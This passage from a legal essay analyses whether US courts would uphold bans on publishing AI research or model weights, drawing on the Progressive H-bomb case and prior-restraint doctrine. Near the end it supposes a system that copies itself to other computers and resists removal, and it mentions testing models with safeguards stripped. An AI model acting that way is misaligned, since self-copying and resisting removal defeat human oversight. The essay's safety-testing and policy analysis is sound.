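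### How the test differs from strict scrutiny

Strict scrutiny lets the government act against a risk, as it did in *Holder*, while Stewart's test requires proof that publishing a particular document will "surely" result in damage. Suppose officials could prove that publishing one paper would raise the probability of human extinction by one percentage point. They might win under strict scrutiny if no milder measure would prevent the increase, but they would lose under Stewart's test because a 1% chance of damage falls short of certainty.

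The Supreme Court has not always required so much certainty. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), it reviewed an order that kept reporters from publishing a murder suspect's confession before his trial. Chief Justice Warren Burger applied Judge Hand's formula from *Dennis*, which lets a graver harm make up for a lower probability. But he also asked whether other measures would protect the trial and whether the order would work, and the Court ruled for the press. A government lawyer could cite the case to argue for a less demanding test than Stewart's, but would then have to answer Burger's other questions.

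Courts are harsher on prior restraints partly because people who disobey them usually cannot defend themselves by arguing that they were unconstitutional. A scientist who violates a criminal statute by publishing can make that argument at her trial. If she defies a court order not to publish, a judge can jail her for contempt even if the order was invalid. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 1967 to Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights marchers in Birmingham, Alabama. A prior restraint also makes it hard to judge whether it was justified, because the public never sees what the censor removed.

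The test a publication ban must pass therefore depends on its form. A statute that only punishes authors after they publish is usually not a prior restraint, so the government would have to pass strict scrutiny but not Stewart's test. Under the classification scheme that Mark and Scher analyze, researchers would have to wait for the government to declassify their findings. They conclude that enforcing it could lead to a "classic prior restraint", which a court would allow only with "hard evidence" of the danger. They add that classifying research is not by itself a prior restraint. The restraint on the *New York Times* began only when the government asked a court to stop publication.

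### The hydrogen bomb article

One federal judge, Robert Warren, has found that a publication met Stewart's test, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The defendants were the political magazine *The Progressive*, two of its editors, and the freelance writer Howard Morland, who planned to publish an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It."

Morland opposed nuclear weapons and thought secrecy kept ordinary citizens out of the debate about them. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) recalls that he began with encyclopedias. Two of the articles he found were by Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, physicists who had helped design the bomb, and both had roughly correct drawings with misleading captions. He needed a few months to work out the rest.

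In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which protects information called Restricted Data. This includes all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and about producing nuclear material or using it to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because no official has to mark it secret. The act could therefore cover ideas that Morland had pieced together from encyclopedias. Disclosing Restricted Data is a crime if the person has reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the government can ask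 a judge to prevent the disclosure.

Both sides filed sworn statements from distinguished scientists. Bethe said the design concepts in the manuscript were not in the public literature, and the secretaries of state and defense predicted publication would help more countries get hydrogen bombs. The magazine's experts said the information was already available to anyone who looked hard enough. According to one statement excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the bomb's basic secret took up eleven lines of the manuscript. Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided it would only give him more opinions.

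He found that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources. He did not think it was a set of instructions, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement" and a country would also need advanced industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it might let a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and finish sooner. As an example, he described how French physicists in the late 1930s had failed to see that the neutrons released by splitting an atom could split others, an elementary mistake that no one noticed for about a year.

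Warren then compared the two errors he might make. If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights with what he believed was the first order of its kind in American history. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", in which case freedom of the press would no longer matter. He reasoned that people can repeal a bad law or overthrow a dictator but cannot correct a mistake that ends human life. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

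Warren offered to send the dispute to a panel of mediators, but the parties did not settle, and he issued a preliminary injunction. The injunction, as quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, barred the magazine from publishing anything in the article that the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data, so a government official would decide exactly what the order covered.

### Why *The Progressive* is weak authority

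The secret became public while the magazine was appealing. In June 1979, MPR (1979), Minnesota's public radio network, recorded the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, describing a *Milwaukee Sentinel* article on thermonuclear weapons that reporter Joe Manning had written after one week of research in public libraries. The court's order barred Knoll from telling his audience whether the article was accurate.

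In September the *Press Connection*, another Madison newspaper, printed a letter from an amateur researcher that explained much of what the government wanted to suppress. The government abandoned the case the next day. The only appellate ruling, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), reads only "Dismissed". Morland's article appeared unchanged in the November issue.

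Warren's decision has little legal force. A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and this was only a preliminary ruling that no higher court reviewed. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

His reasoning also does not satisfy the test he said the government had met. He found that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized nation and "could materially reduce" the time it needed. Brennan had written in 1971 that predictions about what "could" or "might" happen were not enough. A country that read the article would still have needed years to build a bomb, so the damage would not have been immediate in any ordinary sense.

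Later events did not bear out the government's forecast. Morland points out that more than two decades after publication, the same five countries were still the only acknowledged thermonuclear powers. The physicist Freeman Dyson had told him that millions of people would suffer because of the article, but retracted this in a 1984 book. Morland is not a neutral source, North Korea did announce a hydrogen bomb test in 2017, and the danger could have been real even if no disaster followed. But the article clearly did not cause damage as direct and immediate as Warren had found it would.

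A government defending an AI ban would still cite the case, because Warren explicitly considered the possibility that everyone would die and concluded that it justified censorship. A judge who feared wrongly allowing publication more than wrongly banning it might find him persuasive. Others would notice that he gave up the requirement of near-certainty because the feared harm was so large, and that Hand's formula is dangerous because it allows the same reasoning.

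### Is a training method like a bomb design?

*Attention Is All You Need*, published in 2017 by researchers mostly at Google, introduced the transformer. If any AI paper has brought superintelligence closer, this one has, so it is a good test of whether the government could have justified suppressing a general training method.

Morland's article described one weapon, and an official could mark the dangerous lines to delete. The transformer paper reported better translations from English into German and French. A censor reading it in 2017 would have had no particular reason to stop it, and could have been sure of catching it only by suppressing a great many similar papers. Officials now know more about which methods are powerful, but they still cannot reliably tell from a first paper whether a new method will matter as much as the transformer did.

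Warren also did not have to predict whether a hydrogen bomb would work, because the United States had exploded its first in 1952. The government has no comparable proof about AI, even after the 2026 break-ins.

The steps between publication and disaster are harder to compare. A country that learned the hydrogen bomb's secret still needed scarce materials, a large weapons industry and a fission bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb. An AI developer that already owns a data center could start using a better training method within weeks, so the AI paper could take effect sooner. But the developer would then have to train a dangerous system and lose control of it, and every effort to stop the system would have to fail. Publishing the paper would therefore lead to harm much less directly than printing the sailing date of a troop ship.

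A hydrogen bomb design also has little use except for building bombs, whereas researchers have used transformers to predict protein shapes and translate languages. Even safety research can make AI more capable. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a way to train AI systems using people's judgments of their behavior. The method was meant partly to keep AI in line with human wishes, and it later helped companies turn raw language models into useful chatbots. A censor would have had to decide whether to suppress an important safety technique because of its other uses. A law that covered such papers would be badly overinclusive under strict scrutiny.

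Much of the relevant science is already public. Textbooks explain how to train a neural network, and anyone can download working code. The leading companies keep many of their newest methods secret, so a publication ban would mainly affect universities and companies that share their work. A secretive developer could still use the same methods in its own data centers. If the danger is loss of control, that is a serious gap, and the government could close it only by restricting training as well.

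Secrecy might still delay the spread of a dangerous method, as Warren thought it would for the hydrogen bomb. But Morland cites a 1970 Defense Department task force that thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years. An AI method would probably become known sooner, since rival companies work on similar problems and hire one another's staff.

Congress would also struggle to copy the Atomic Energy Act's definition. The Energy Department booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* explains that nuclear weapons seemed so different from other weapons that slowing their spread required extraordinary measures. The act can single out weapon design because most of physics lies outside it. Nobody has drawn a similar line within AI. A law that applied to all data about how to train advanced AI would cover a large part of computer science,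 and a physics professor's paper on faster matrix arithmetic might be born secret.

A ban on publishing general training methods would almost certainly fail Stewart's test. It would probably also fail strict scrutiny, even if a judge accepted that extinction was a real risk, because the government could not show that suppressing any particular class of papers was necessary to reduce that risk.

### Why model weights are different

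Nobody can read model weights as an argument or an idea, and courts have not settled whether releasing them counts as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections regardless. If strict scrutiny applies, the government would find it easier to show that a ban on releasing weights is narrowly tailored than a ban on publishing research, because the ban on weights would suppress far fewer ideas.

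A company barred from releasing a model's weights could still publish a paper about how it built the model, report what the model did in tests, and let the public use it online. Users could not modify the model, run it privately, or examine its inner workings. Independent researchers often need the weights to study whether a model is safe, but a law could reduce this problem by letting them work with the weights in a secure facility.

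Nobody can take back AI research or model weights once they are public. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered this kind of problem in *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016). Defense Distributed, a company, had put plans for a plastic pistol online, and people had downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the government told it to take them down. It wanted to post its files again while its lawsuit continued. Two of the three judges refused to allow this, partly because the files would stay online permanently even if the company later lost, whereas a delay would harm the company only temporarily.

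Here an appeals court relied on much the same asymmetry that Warren did. The judges did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the files, so the case would help the government mainly at the start of a lawsuit, when a company asks a court to suspend the ban.

Secrecy also works better for weights than for ideas. Two scientists can think of the same algorithm, but a rival without the weights would have to use an enormous amount of computation to train an equivalent model. It might need less with distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that US officials have accused Chinese developers of doing this with American models. So withholding weights would delay rivals longer than withholding a paper would, but not indefinitely.

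Most importantly, officials can test a finished model before anyone releases it. They could remove its safeguards, as a criminal would, and see whether it could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. If it could, the government would have specific evidence about the weights it wanted to suppress. It could not get such evidence about a paper whose main danger lay in what other scientists might do with it ten years later.

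A blanket ban on releasing weights would still have problems, because it would cover harmless models along with dangerous ones and leave Americans free to download powerful models from China. Congress could forbid those downloads too, but that would restrict Americans' right to receive material from abroad, which the Supreme Court has protected since its 1965 ruling on communist propaganda. The ban would also do little about a model that escaped control inside the company that built it.

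A licensing system would be easier to defend than a flat ban. Mark and Scher call it an "administrative prior restraint", which courts can allow if it has enough safeguards. Officials must apply clear standards and decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. The last three safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. Clear standards may be the hardest to provide. In July 2026, Axios reported that the United States had no detailed safety standards for AI models and that the administration was still developing them.

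### Withholding research voluntarily

Scientists and companies sometimes keep dangerous findings secret even when no law requires it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

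Challengers of a publication ban would use this example to show that voluntary restraint works. The government would have to prove that other developers would be less careful, which is plausible because only one needs to publish. But challengers could also use the companies' statement to argue that a ban would fail. The companies note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

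It is not clear how voluntary the restraint was. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the National Security Agency had told AI laboratories to stop using AI for encryption research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work at the agency's request. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work and let it see significant findings first.

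The government may ask a company to keep research secret, but it may not threaten the company into doing so. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. The commission had no power to ban the books, but its letters mentioned prosecution, and a police officer visited afterwards. The Supreme Court treated this as a system of prior restraint, and the Pentagon Papers opinion quotes the case. A request from the agency would raise the same issue if officials hinted that a company might lose contracts for refusing. Mandatory clearance would go further, because scientists would need the government's permission to do the research at all.

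*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts think such controls would damage national security. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues for responsible disclosure, in which researchers first tell the people who can fix a flaw. This works well for cryptography because companies can replace a broken code. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, after which secrecy about the old weaknesses will matter much less to them. Responsible disclosure works less well for a method of building superintelligence, because there may be nothing to fix and no date after which publication would be safe.

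### Four other alternatives to a ban

Delaying publication is milder than permanent secrecy. In December 2011, a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. The journals held the papers while scientists and governments debated the risk. The board reversed its recommendation in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and the journals then published both papers in full.

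Congress could turn this into a rule for AI by requiring researchers to notify the government 60 days before publishing certain papers. Officials would use the time to warn people or prepare defenses, and would need a court's approval for a longer delay. The rule would still be a prior restraint, and Brennan objected even to temporary ones. But it would do much less damage to science than indefinite classification. To justify a permanent ban, the government would have to show that a delay of 60 days, or even a year, would not be enough.

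Funding conditions restrict only researchers who accept public money. A 1985 directive from President Ronald Reagan, for example, made classification the normal way to control federally funded basic research and otherwise left the results unrestricted. Courts can also strike down funding conditions, as a federal judge did in 1991 with a contract term that let health officials stop Stanford University from publishing preliminary findings about an artificial heart. But the government could easily prove that funding conditions are an inadequate alternative to a publication ban, because private companies pay for most work on the largest AI models.

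Export controls might keep unreleased weights away from foreign buyers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, and in May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule exempted weights that a developer had already published. Without such an exemption, export controls become a publication ban, because anything on a public website is available in every country. *Bernstein* involved the same dispute over an encryption program.

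Of the alternatives to an injunction, the Pentagon Papers case most clearly supports penalties after publication. Justice White wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions under some secrecy laws on facts that would not justify an injunction. One of those laws protects classified information about codes, but it would not obviously cover a weakness in a code discovered by a private mathematician, since her finding is not classified unless Congress says so.

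Federal law already makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime, or knows that the student intends to use it for one. A similar law for AI would not apply to ordinary researchers. The government would object that it also would not apply to people like Morland, who publish because they believe openness makes everyone safer. A broader law might deter them, but it could not make published information secret again, and Mark and Scher note that a trial can reveal more secrets.

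A broader law would also have to pass strict scrutiny or something close to it. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing truthful information that it obtained lawfully, unless the punishment serves an interest "of the highest order". An AI researcher publishing her own discovery would have at least as good a claim. Preventing extinction would qualify as such an interest, so the case would again depend on evidence about the particular finding.

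### What the government could probably restrict

Congress has the best chance of restricting an unpublished file or set of instructions that officials have tested and shown to provide a working means of mass killing. The best example is the weights of a particular model that, with its safeguards removed, can reliably help an amateur obtain a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Specific instructions for getting the same help from a model might also qualify.

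A ban limited to such material would be easier to justify than a ban on AI research. The government would have test results to show a judge, and few steps would remain between release and harm. The file would have little value as an expression of ideas, and nobody could recall it after release. A carefully written law would require the government to prove all this in court for each model or set of instructions. It would end the restriction once the same information was public elsewhere, avoiding a repeat of the dispute over *The Progressive*. It would also let scientists report that a model had failed a safety test, as long as they left out the dangerous details.

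Even this ban would not clearly satisfy Stewart's test, because a criminal would still have to choose to use the model and succeed in making the pathogen. The government could argue that a court should treat the danger as immediate because the release of the weights is the last chance to prevent the harm. That argument would stretch the meaning of "immediate", though much less than Warren did.

The equivalent for loss of control would be a system that, in realistic tests, had already copied itself to other computers and resisted removal. The government could compare its weights to a computer virus, which people release for its effects rather than to communicate. But a paper explaining a cheaper way to train any model would remain legal, even though MIRI wants to limit such research too.
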